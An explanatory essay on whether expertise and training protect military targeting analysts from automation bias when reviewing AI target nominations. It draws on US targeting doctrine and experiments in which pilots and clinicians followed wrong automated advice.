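# Whether expertise and training protect targeting analysts from automation bias

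## What a targeting analyst checks, and how a wrong nomination gets through

Targeting analysts, whom the US military also calls targeteers, develop and verify targets before a commander approves a strike. They work out what a building, vehicle, person or network is, what it does for the adversary, where it is and what is nearby. Software now helps find candidates by combining imagery, intercepted communications and other data, and proposes people, objects or places for an analyst to review. These proposals are called machine nominations.

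Some machine nominations are wrong, and the analyst is there to catch them. Psychologists have long known that people who work with a reliable aid come to use its output instead of searching for and weighing evidence themselves, a tendency they call automation bias. How well skill and training protect an analyst from this bias depends on what the analyst can check, and on what happens in the analyst's mind when a check fails.

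### From fused data to the commander

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on American military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches how a nomination might arise. Analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in an area. The system draws on intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles at one site, and social media posts in which civilians mention unusual military movement. It returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilian infrastructure for each target. One analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already on station, but their munition has a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer then have to weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger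 to civilians.

The scene is invented, but tools for most of it exist. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists the tasks that AI tools support in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that US forces use for targeting. The tools help fuse intelligence, spot and classify objects and people, model and rank courses of action, estimate collateral damage and assess a strike afterwards. Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia, who wrote the commentary, stress that no algorithm turns all the raw data into a finished, approved target. They also concede that outsiders don't know how much human oversight these functions had during the strikes on Iran.

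The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine for joint targeting, describes a cycle of six phases. Analysts work mostly in target development, the phase right after the commander sets objectives and guidance. Staff open an electronic target folder for each possible target, a set of linked records containing intelligence, planning and legal information about it. They build the folder in basic, intermediate and advanced stages. If the folder meets the command's quality standards after the intermediate stage, the target joins a list of candidates.

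A commander may then have a target vetted, which means asking the intelligence agencies whether it does what the folder claims. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and advise against using it on every target, because that would strain the agencies and divert effort from high-risk cases. The agencies' answers do not limit the commander's authority to strike. A candidate must also pass validation, in which a board or similar body checks it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Candidates that pass go on a list of targets that forces may engage, with or without restrictions. A separate no-strike list holds objects that international law or the rules of engagement protect. The staff judge advocate, the command's lawyer, advises on targets and decisions, and the commander or a delegate approves the final, prioritized list.

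The process described above is deliberate targeting. Doctrine also provides a quicker process, called dynamic targeting, for targets that forces encounter but had not planned to strike, usually within the current 24-hour period. In a crisis, the staff may shorten the background analysis of the adversary's systems, but they must still gather enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements.

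Most people in this chain rely on the folder's description of the target. Suppose the concealed vehicles in the memo's scene are really a road-building firm's trucks, parked under netting for shade. The lawyer considers whether a military convoy at that place is a lawful target, and rightly concludes that it is. The collateral estimate covers the people around the trucks but leaves out the drivers, whom the folder lists as soldiers. These later checks can all be done competently and the strike can still be a disaster. A second set of experts would examine the trucks' identity only during vetting, which is optional, so a great deal depends on the analyst's own check of the nomination.

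### What there is to check, and against what

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) requires a folder at the basic stage to give the target's identity, location, function and significance to the adversary. The intermediate stage adds a physical description, an account of everything the target does, the expected consequences of acting against it, its critical elements, the source documents and any collateral concerns. The advanced stage adds weapons, aimpoints and the full collateral damage estimate.

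The analyst can test most of these entries. For the trucks, the analyst can check the satellite image for military features and see how old it is. The age matters because the trucks may have moved since. The standards define a vehicle's location as its last known position, its operating area or the place where forces will engage it, together with the time of that information. The analyst can read the intercept to find out whether the enemy commanders named this site or only the district. A social media post about "army trucks" may come from someone who saw the same netting from the road. The analyst can also ask for new imagery, though that takes time and a sensor that others may need.

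The sample folders in the standards show what such checks can find. In one, for a fictional intercontinental missile, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency approves the target but comments that an "Unidentified Area" on the graphic is a recreation area and that the folder lacks a statement of collateral concerns. An analyst with the right imagery had caught what the folder left out. The same sample also contains inconsistencies that seem unintended. The basic section describes the target as a missile, but the description that follows is of an internet router with USB ports and two antennas. The collateral entry puts a mosque to the north-west, while the later damage estimate puts it to the south-south-west. Although the folder is only a template, it shows that a careful reader can find errors of this kind by comparing a folder's parts, without any outside source.

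Other errors leave the folder consistent. If software misreads the trucks and then bases the description, the function and the summary of sources on that misreading, all the entries will agree. Verification means checking a nomination against evidence that could show it to be wrong, such as the original image or a source the software never used, rather than against more text from the same software.

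Even records that look independent may share a fault. According to a RUSI paper, the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 civilians, appears to have resulted from faulty historical data. The paper attributes the strike to human error, specifically a lack of diligence in the target intelligence, but says AI tools almost certainly played some part in tracking, modelling or matching weapons to the target. It does not show an analyst deferring to a machine, so the case is poor evidence of automation bias. The case does show that checking a nomination against an outdated record has little value, because the two could match and reassure the analyst even though the nomination is wrong.

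### Bias, complacency and two kinds of error

People use several terms loosely here, but the experiments depend on the distinctions between them. The first term is automation bias, which means accepting a system's output in place of the evidence. An analyst who reads "military convoy, 94 per cent" and approves the entry without opening the image shows automation bias, even if the trucks do turn out to be a military convoy.

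Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. For example, an analyst might open the source image for every nomination in the first week but only one in twenty by the third month, even though the software and the consequences of a mistake haven't changed. This may go on for a long time before anything goes wrong. Nobody can check everything equally hard, so a low rate of checking is complacent only if it is too low for how often the system fails and how serious the failures are.

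An analyst can make two kinds of error when using the software. A commission error is following a wrong machine recommendation, as when the analyst approves the road-builders' trucks as a convoy. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the convoy is real, but the software's list of nearby civilian sites leaves out a clinic that is clearly visible across the road in the image. The analyst sees no clinic on the list and moves on.

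None of these terms describes how an analyst feels about the software. Slides published by the National Academies distinguish trust, which is a subjective attitude, from dependence, which is behaviour. The correlation between the two is often low. People ignore an aid they trust if they enjoy doing the task themselves, and they rely on an aid they distrust when the workload is high or a supervisor insists. An analyst can therefore express suspicion of the software and still approve its nominations, which a survey of attitudes would not show.

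### What counts as expertise

The word "expert" covers at least three things. Domain experience is skill and years in the task itself, such as reading imagery. It lets an analyst see that the spacing of the trucks is wrong for a military unit, or that the netting is the kind that builders buy. System experience is time working with a particular automated aid, including seeing it fail. After a year with one classifier, an analyst might know that it mistakes water tankers for fuel trucks in low light. General knowledge of AI means understanding how a model learns from examples, why it can be wrong despite a high confidence score, and how old or corrupted data affects its output.

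People often have one of these kinds of expertise without the others. An imagery analyst with fifteen years' experience may be using a new tool for the first time. An engineer may understand the model thoroughly but be unable to tell an armoured personnel carrier from a tractor. The value of system experience also depends on what happened during it. An analyst who has used an aid for a thousand hours without seeing it fail learns mainly to treat checking as a waste of time.

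Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon teach operators and commanders about AI, specifically how AI systems fail. They also warn that repeatedly deferring to a system's recommendations may erode the ability to make complex assessments unaided. If they are right, analysts can lose skills they gained from domain experience while still on the job, and their years of service will then overstate the skill they have left.

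### Why checking fades

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on complacency and automation bias, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Researchers had mostly treated them as separate subjects.

In their account, complacency appears when operators have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An analyst with a queue of nominations, a briefing to write and a colleague on the phone gives less attention to a reliable aid's output because it seems to need the least. As long as the aid is right, checking it less saves time and does no harm, so the analyst becomes a little more willing to do it again, and it becomes a habit. When the analyst notices a failure, trust falls and checking increases again.

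If one nomination in ten is wrong, an analyst who approves twenty without checking them has only about a 12 per cent chance of having passed no bad ones. If one in a hundred is wrong, the chance is about 82 per cent. More accurate software can therefore encourage carelessness, because analysts go longer without a bad result. In the model, a failure matters only if the operator notices it, so a wrong nomination that nobody discovers has the same effect on the analyst as a right one.

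Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the studies they reviewed that automation bias occurs in both naive and expert participants, affects teams as well as individuals, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Complacency also occurred in both naive and expert participants, and simple practice did not overcome it.

Parasuraman and Manzey's claim is a blunt answer to the hope that good analysts are safe, but it leaves more open than it seems to. Finding the bias in experts doesn't show that they have as much of it as novices. Training that fails to prevent the bias could still reduce it, and any commander would want a course that halved the number of wrong nominations an analyst accepted. The phrase "simple practice" also leaves open whether another kind might do better, such as practice in which the aid fails. And the review covered work from before 2010, when nobody was testing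 analysts on nominations from modern AI. Anyone arguing that expertise or training protects analysts still has to answer the claim, and to specify which expertise, which training, and how large a reduction they mean.

### The first failure

If noticing a failure makes people start checking again, the first failure should be the most dangerous. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment on that first failure. Participants ran a simulated industrial process and had to diagnose its faults. Some had a decision aid that worked perfectly for several trials, long enough for them to depend on it, and then failed without warning. The aid stopped giving advice to one group and gave wrong advice to another. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

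When the aid was correct, people diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with less effort. When it failed, all three got worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy far more than missing advice did. Wickens and colleagues attributed the slower diagnoses and somewhat more frequent mistakes without advice to complacency, and the larger loss of accuracy from wrong advice to automation bias. People without advice knew they still had to make a diagnosis, unlike those who had already been given a wrong one.

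For an analyst, then, a false nomination is probably more dangerous than a blank screen. This comparison does not apply to every omission error. An analyst can usually tell when an aid has dropped out, but if software lists four civilian sites near a target and leaves out a fifth, the list looks complete and the analyst has no cue to start searching. That case may be closer to wrong advice than to missing advice. Wickens and colleagues recommended that decision aids show lower confidence where the situation is uncertain. The imagined system in the policy memo does this with its confidence levels, but they help only if they fall when the software is wrong.

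The pattern extends beyond one simulation. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) compared automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. The more of the work an aid takes over, the more it helps when it is right and the more it hurts when it is wrong, especially on the first failure, which the operator does not expect. He drew on a meta-analysis and on an experiment with a simulated robotic arm. People steered the arm by hand, steered it with a guidance line on the screen, or let an autopilot follow the line. The system worked without fault through hours of practice and six trials, then received wrong coordinates on the seventh. The line now ran into a table, and the proximity warning failed as well. The autopilot had given the best results on normal trials and gave the worst on this one. The guidance line alone had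 helped on normal trials and did very little harm when it was wrong.

Wickens attributes poor recovery partly to people not noticing that something is wrong, and partly to their not understanding what it is. Their skills may also have declined from disuse. He admits that the link between more automation and less awareness of the situation was weak in the meta-analysis, though statistically significant, and that a correlation does not prove a cause. The link is still relevant to how software presents a nomination. Software that gathers the relevant images and intercepts leaves the judgment to the analyst, whereas software that offers a ranked target with a weapon already matched to it has completed most of the steps toward a decision.

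In one experiment from the talk, part of her doctoral research in Singapore, Fitri Trapsilawati gave 48 people with air traffic control experience an aid that advised how to keep aircraft apart. The aid was perfectly reliable for several blocks of traffic, then recommended a manoeuvre that would take an aircraft out of one conflict and into another. Despite their experience, the participants did worse at this first failure. Performance fell much less among the half who had an extra display showing the aircraft and their altitudes from the side. There was no group of novices, so the study could not measure how much experience helped. It does suggest that experienced controllers are better able to catch bad advice when they can see the information needed to check it.

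### How a wrong nomination gets past a check

Back to the road-builders' trucks. The analyst has approved them, and an inquiry wants to know how. There are three possibilities.

The analyst may never have looked at the evidence that contradicted the nomination. They may have read the summary and skipped the image, or opened only one image out of three. This is the commonsense picture of automation bias, and expertise could plausibly help against it. An analyst with domain experience knows which image would settle the matter, so a proper check takes less time. An analyst who has watched this particular classifier fail has a reason to spend that time. But the drift toward less checking that Parasuraman and Manzey describe works against both advantages, and it has longer to develop in analysts with long service.

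The analyst may also have opened the image and looked straight at the trucks without noticing the civilian markings, because their attention was elsewhere or they had already settled on "convoy". This failure is the hardest for training to prevent, because the analyst believes the check took place. An instruction to verify every nomination doesn't help someone who thinks they are already doing so. Domain experience might help the analyst notice the markings, but it might equally make them quicker to see a familiar shape in an ambiguous one. General knowledge of AI seems unlikely to help at all, since the lapse is in the analyst's attention and has little to do with the model.

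The remaining possibility is that the analyst saw the markings and understood them, but discounted them because the software's confidence score was high, it had been right for weeks, and militaries do sometimes borrow civilian trucks. Expertise can help most here, because the analyst already has the evidence and only has to weigh it correctly. Domain experience gives the analyst reason to trust their own reading, and experience with the system lets them recall other mistakes it made with high confidence scores. Knowledge of AI helps them see that the 94 per cent is the software's rating of its own conclusion and provides no evidence beyond the image itself.

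Discounting the markings can be reasonable. Suppose that one nomination in ten is wrong, and that markings like these turn up twice as often on wrongly nominated trucks as on real convoys. The chance that this nomination is wrong then rises from 10 per cent to about 18, so the software is still probably right. If the markings turn up twenty times as often on wrongly nominated trucks, the chance is about 69 per cent. An expert's main contribution is to know which case applies. Yet even 18 per cent would be an alarming chance of error for a strike, and the sensible response is to look further before deciding. Expertise does not control whether an analyst has time to do that.

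### Telling wrong from right

An analyst who rejects every recommendation will make no commission errors, but will also reject the correct recommendations. Commanders need analysts with discrimination, the ability to accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. People who call for healthy scepticism often confuse this ability with a general readiness to reject.

In a hypothetical set of 100 machine nominations, 10 are wrong. Analyst A rejects 8 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones. Analyst B also rejects 8 of the wrong ones, but rejects 45 of the right ones too. A third analyst accepts all 100.

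| Analyst | Wrong nominations rejected (of 10) | Right nominations rejected (of 90) | Correct decisions (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 89 | about 2.1 |
| B | 8 | 45 | 53 | about 0.8 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 | no sign of discrimination |

The last column gives d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a person tells wrong nominations from right ones, separately from how ready they are to reject nominations in general. It comes from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for separating the two. Each rejection rate is converted into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations, and d′ is the difference between them: d′ = z(share of wrong nominations rejected) − z(share of right nominations rejected). A scores z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and B scores z(0.80) − z(0.50) = 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. Someone who rejected at random would score zero.

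Both analysts look sceptical, and each let two wrong nominations through, which is the error that would worry an inquiry. But B rejected 53 nominations to catch 8 wrong ones, when rejecting 53 at random would have caught about 5. A caught 8 by rejecting only 17, when rejecting 17 at random would have caught fewer than 2.

The column of correct decisions can also mislead. The analyst who accepts everything scores 90, a point better than A, because wrong nominations are rare. A unit that graded its analysts on correct decisions would therefore favor the one who accepts every nomination.

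Research on training can mistake general distrust for better judgment. If a course teaches analysts to distrust the software and they then reject more wrong nominations, they may have become better at spotting errors, or they may only be rejecting more nominations of every kind. An experimenter who includes only wrong recommendations cannot tell which. In the field, needless rejections use up time and sensors, and people who have learned to expect false alarms may start to ignore an aid or switch it off.

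The gap between the two analysts is clearest when both reject the same number of right nominations. Assume that each keeps their own d′ and changes only how readily they reject. If A rejected half of the right nominations, as B does, A would catch nearly all of the 10 wrong ones. If B rejected only 9 right nominations, as A does, B would catch about 3 wrong ones.

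## What happened when experienced pilots were given wrong automated cues

In the 1990s the American psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka worked with NASA on a series of experiments to find out what pilots did when an automated aid was wrong. Airline pilots ought to be hard to mislead, because they train for years, rehearse emergencies in simulators and can check the computer's output against their instruments. Mosier and Skitka also gave students simpler versions of the same problem, which offers some idea of what professional skill adds.

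### A fire warning with no fire

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported the main experiment with professionals. The participants were pilots of aircraft with glass cockpits, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. They flew simulated flights in which they could make both commission errors and omission errors.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a false engine-fire warning in the group's trials with pilots. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While they prepared, the experimenters reminded them of five other indicators they could check for an engine fire. During the flight, the screen for engine readings and warnings falsely reported a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots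 answered that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Shutting down an engine after a doubtful fire warning might be the cautious choice, because a real fire can destroy an aircraft, while an airliner can usually fly on with one engine off. The pilots themselves, however, judged that leaving the engine on was safer. But they gave that answer after the flight, without time pressure, when some may have guessed what the test was about.

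Caution can't explain the result of a 1992 study by Mosier's group, described in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 per cent of the pilots using it complied. Of those with a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake. An engine fire is confusing enough that some pilots will pick the wrong engine without automated advice, but the advice tripled the share who did.

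The 1998 study also found that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been present. A pilot who shut down a healthy engine might sincerely recall a high temperature reading, because a fire would have produced one. Similarly, an analyst questioned after a bad strike might honestly describe an image that confirmed the nomination when no such image existed. The inquiry would then blame the evidence, although the analyst had never made the check. A log of the files the analyst opened would be more reliable, but it could not show what the analyst noticed in them.

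Mosier and colleagues also tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would help. The accountability they imposed had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable, both for their performance and for how they used the automation, were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), an earlier research summary by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots, though the pilots may well be the same ones.

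The 1998 data don't establish that a sense of responsibility protects people. The researchers found the link only after the experiment, and the causation could run the other way, since a pilot who has just checked everything carefully has good reason to report feeling responsible. A commander would also have trouble using this result, because accountability imposed by someone else made no measurable difference.

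### Students with the same problem

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the student experiment that she, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenter told this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

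Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted it. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

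By the crude measure of total correct responses, the aid still helped. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. On the 88 events the aid handled correctly, they gave about 83 correct responses, against 72. As with the hypothetical analyst who accepts every nomination, a good overall score hid poor performance on the events the aid did not handle correctly.

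These figures do not show whether the pilots did better than the students, or by how much. The students' 65 per cent comes from six minor events with nothing at stake, while the pilots' near-total compliance comes from one alarming event that seemed to require action. A fair comparison would need both groups to do the same task.

The pilots understood engines and could correctly say what evidence a fire diagnosis requires, whereas the experimenter had to tell the students which instruments to trust. But people in both groups knew that the aid could be wrong and where to look for better evidence, and most followed it anyway. The pilots' training didn't reliably make them use what they knew when the warning appeared.

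On average, the students also underestimated the aid. They guessed that it was about 82 per cent reliable both at announcing events and at giving correct instructions, when the true figure was 94 per cent for each. The more often a student thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer wrong instructions they tended to follow (a correlation of −0.44). Suspicion may have protected these students, or it may have resulted from good checking, since catching the aid in an error would naturally raise a student's estimate of how often it erred.

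### A second person and an order to verify

Skitka's next experiment tested whether a second person, like the second pilot on an airliner, would guard against these errors. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and both watched for events. The second student also solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

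The pairs did no better than the individuals. Across the experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31 per cent) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If the two members of a pair had each missed 31 per cent of events independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, an improvement that should have been easy to see.

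According to Aviation Today, Skitka's explanations include social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. She suggests that people may loaf in the same way when their teammate is a computer. Another possible explanation is that the second student was busy with arithmetic. A co-pilot whose only job was to monitor might have caught more errors, but few workplaces can spare someone for that.

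NASA ran a parallel study with professional pilots in two-person crews and found that they made these errors too. The study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it could not measure the benefit of a second pilot.

Skitka's student experiment also compared three kinds of training. The experimenters told some participants that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and told others that they must. They told a third group to check the aid and explained what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

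| Training | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Taught about the two kinds of error, and told to check | 2.59 |

Explaining the errors significantly reduced commission errors, by about a third compared with the ordinary training. The order to check and the on-screen reminder had no reliable effect, and none of the training reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the 2000 journal article on the experiment.

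The best-trained students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. The training therefore reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, which is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion. It is also unclear whether the students got better at telling correct instructions from wrong ones, because Skitka gives no figures for how often each group followed the aid's correct instructions.

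The two kinds of error differ because a wrong instruction gives the operator something to check. When the aid misses a problem, nothing prompts a check, so the operator will find the problem only by watching the gauges all the time, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over. A rule that analysts must verify every machine nomination has the same gap, because it gives nobody a reason to look for what the software left out.

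### What flight hours teach

None of these results compares experienced and inexperienced pilots. The 1998 study apparently did, since Jovchevski and colleagues cite it as finding that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. If that is right, experience did not protect these pilots and was associated with worse performance.

Jovchevski and colleagues mention this finding only in passing, as a caution against generalising from a study of radiologists in which the less experienced were more likely to follow an AI system. They do not say how many pilots there were, how large the difference was or how Mosier and colleagues measured experience. The abstract of the 1998 paper, which covers accountability and false memories, does not mention experience. The finding casts some doubt on the idea that experience protects pilots, but it is weak evidence that experience makes them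 more prone to automation bias.

How experience is measured matters because a pilot's flight hours can reflect domain experience, meaning flying in general, or system experience, meaning use of a particular kind of cockpit. In the 1990s, a captain near retirement might have had 15,000 flight hours, mostly in older aircraft with dials, while a younger colleague had 3,000 hours, almost all in glass cockpits. The captain had more domain experience but less system experience. If pilots with more total hours made more omission errors, the cause might be long exposure to automation, unfamiliarity with the new screens, or age.

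Long exposure is a plausible cause, because pilots spend most of their flight hours with automation that works. Suppose that a pilot starts with no idea how often an aid overlooks a problem, and learns only from flights on which it overlooks nothing. After n such flights, a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of a failure on the next flight at 1/(n + 2), which is about 8 per cent after 10 flights and about 0.02 per cent after 5,000.

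Suppose both pilots see the same odd gauge reading while the aid reports nothing. If such a reading is 50 times as likely when the aid has missed a problem as when it has not, the new pilot should put the chance that something is wrong at about 82 per cent, and the veteran at about 1 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from what they have seen, and if the aid really is that reliable, the veteran is usually right to carry on. The danger is the rare flight when the aid has failed, especially if the veteran has by then stopped looking at the gauge.

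Experience can also work in the pilot's favour. A veteran may recognise the odd reading as one that almost never occurs in a healthy aircraft. If the reading is 5,000 times as likely when something is wrong, the veteran's estimate rises from 1 per cent to about 50, which is ample reason to investigate. Thousands of hours of flying teach a pilot both to read the instruments better and to expect the aid to be right, and the balance will vary with the pilot and the kind of failure. Pilots' expectation that the aid is right should be strongest when it gives no warning, because warnings are rare. This would fit a link between experience and omission errors in particular.

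Simulator training does not necessarily reduce a pilot's reliance on automated warnings. A pilot may practise dozens of engine failures, but if the warning system correctly announces every one, each session gives the pilot more reason to trust it. To learn that a warning can be false, or that a problem can occur without one, the pilot has to encounter such a case and recognise it.

Bhana (2010) is more hopeful, arguing in *Trust but Verify*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, that experienced airline pilots have evolved strategies against automation complacency. This is quite possible, and would help explain why serious errors are rarer in service than in these simulators. But the pilots in the fire trial also had a sound strategy, which they described accurately on the questionnaire after failing to use it. Reported strategies are therefore worth testing in staged failures before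 anyone relies on them.

Stroosma and Mulder studied another way automation can make problems harder to notice. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft that gradually lost an engine or accumulated ice, once with the automation flying and once by hand. They noticed the ice slightly sooner when flying by hand, though the difference was only marginally statistically significant. There was no significant difference for the engine failure. When they flew by hand, they mostly discovered the problem from the aircraft's motion or the force on the controls.

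The experiment doesn't compare pilots by experience, and the automation gave no false warnings, so it neither confirms nor overturns the 1998 result. But it suggests that part of a professional's skill depends on physical cues that are easier to pick up when flying by hand. Even a skilled analyst who receives a summary instead of the original images could similarly lose access to useful details.

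The fire trial and the 1998 study are also old, and cockpits and warning systems have changed since the 1990s. Both took place in simulators, where pilots expect something to go wrong. That should make them more watchful than on a routine flight, but they also know that nobody will die if they are careless. The error rates could therefore be higher or lower than in real flying.

### From the cockpit to the analyst's desk

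The pilots followed the false fire warning even though their task was easier than a targeting analyst's in two respects. A pilot who doubts a fire warning can check five other indicators in seconds, while an analyst who doubts a nomination may have to request a new image and wait for it, or may find that the only other description of the target came from the same software. Pilots also learn fairly soon whether they were right, because a mechanic can inspect the engine after landing. Analysts often wait far longer to find out about a target, if they ever do.

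Analysts have an advantage over pilots in deliberate targeting, where they may have hours to examine a folder and do not have to fly an aircraft at the same time. It would therefore be wrong to apply a cockpit error rate to them. It is safer to use the pilot results to examine how a unit judges its own protection against automation bias. An analyst who can explain in an interview exactly how to verify a nomination has shown no more than the pilots did on their questionnaire. A second analyst may add little protection if they are busy with other work and start from the first one's conclusion. Years of service are also a poor guide unless the unit knows how many wrong nominations the analyst met in that time and how many they recognised.

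## How far experience protects clinicians from wrong AI advice

Very few studies of pilots compared veterans with beginners, but medical researchers have made that comparison many times. Some of the work they study resembles an imagery analyst's, since a radiologist also looks for meaningful shapes in images, often with a computer's suggestion alongside.

### Mammograms with the wrong rating attached

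In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
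|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half wrong. The moderately experienced radiologists did only five percentage points better than the inexperienced ones, so the protection either took a long time to develop or was specific to the few very experienced radiologists in the sample.

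The groups scored almost the same when the suggestions were right, so here too an overall accuracy score would hide much of the difference. The scores do not measure how often anyone used the advice, because a veteran who ignored a right suggestion would often have reached the same rating anyway. They therefore cannot show whether the veterans accepted good advice as readily as everyone else.

With 27 people in three groups, a few individuals could shift an average a lot. The figures also don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms with no suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, treats single studies and simulated reading experiments as signals that others still have to test. It seems right to treat these percentages the same way.

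### Eardrums, bones and autism

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested a larger group, 259 Swedish doctors and medical students, on a common childhood problem. Participants saw 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and had to decide whether the ear was normal, acutely infected, or holding fluid without an acute infection. Straight afterwards they diagnosed the same photographs again in a new order, this time with invented probabilities that supposedly came from an AI system. The probabilities favoured the wrong diagnosis for three photographs.

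Hedman and colleagues measured automation bias by comparing how many correct initial diagnoses participants abandoned and how many they kept when the AI was wrong. Across the whole sample, participants abandoned 174 and kept 148, a ratio of about 1.2. The ratio was 1.4 among medical students and 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of clinical experience. The difference looks smaller in percentages, with the students abandoning about 58 per cent of their correct diagnoses and the most experienced doctors about 47 per cent.

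The paper claims that incorrect suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors, but its figures contradict this. The doctors' accuracy on the three photographs fell 20 points, from 56 to 36 per cent, once they saw the AI's answer. The students' accuracy fell 18 points, from 35 to 17 per cent. A ratio below 1 means only that the doctors kept more correct diagnoses than they abandoned. They were still more accurate than the students after seeing the AI's answer, largely because of their higher initial accuracy.

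Some of these changes of mind probably had nothing to do with the AI, since participants also abandoned 284 correct diagnoses that the AI agreed with, about 9 per cent of such cases. The three photographs with wrong advice were also unusually hard. Unaided diagnoses were correct 41 per cent of the time on these photographs, compared with 67 per cent on the others. Participants may have changed their minds more often on the hard photographs even without advice, but no group saw the set twice without advice, so we can't tell how much more often. The most experienced group had only 34 doctors.

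In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested a much less accurate tool, which was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm and hand. Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each judged three random examinations online. They answered first without help, then with a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally with its verdict and a confidence percentage.

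When the AI was wrong, its feedback lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. This fits the idea that experience protects, but the evidence is weak. The final figures for wrong advice come from 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. The researchers recruited participants through social media and a conference, so they may not be typical, and many viewed the images on their phones. The qualified radiographers were more accurate throughout, but not by a statistically significant margin.

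The largest but least reliable gap between trainees and fully trained clinicians appears in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a preprint by Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026). In the study, 21 clinicians each reviewed the records of four children. For two of the children, software marked behaviours relevant to autism and suggested a decision. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training never made the right decision, while fully trained clinicians did so 67 per cent of the time.

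Those percentages describe ten decisions, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians. Six of the ten concerned a child whose record stated the diagnosis of autism in a sentence that Leroy and colleagues had meant to remove. The software wrongly suggested that this child did not have autism, and four of the six clinicians who saw its suggestion got the case wrong. So did three of the six who read the record without the software. The result rests on too few decisions to justify much more than a bigger study.

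### Why the studies disagree

Evidence from the wider literature is also mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, of which 34 examined expertise. Ten of those measured whether clinicians followed the advice. In five, experts followed it less often than non-experts, and the other five showed no clear relationship. Two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice specifically. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, which would rule out the mammography experiment.

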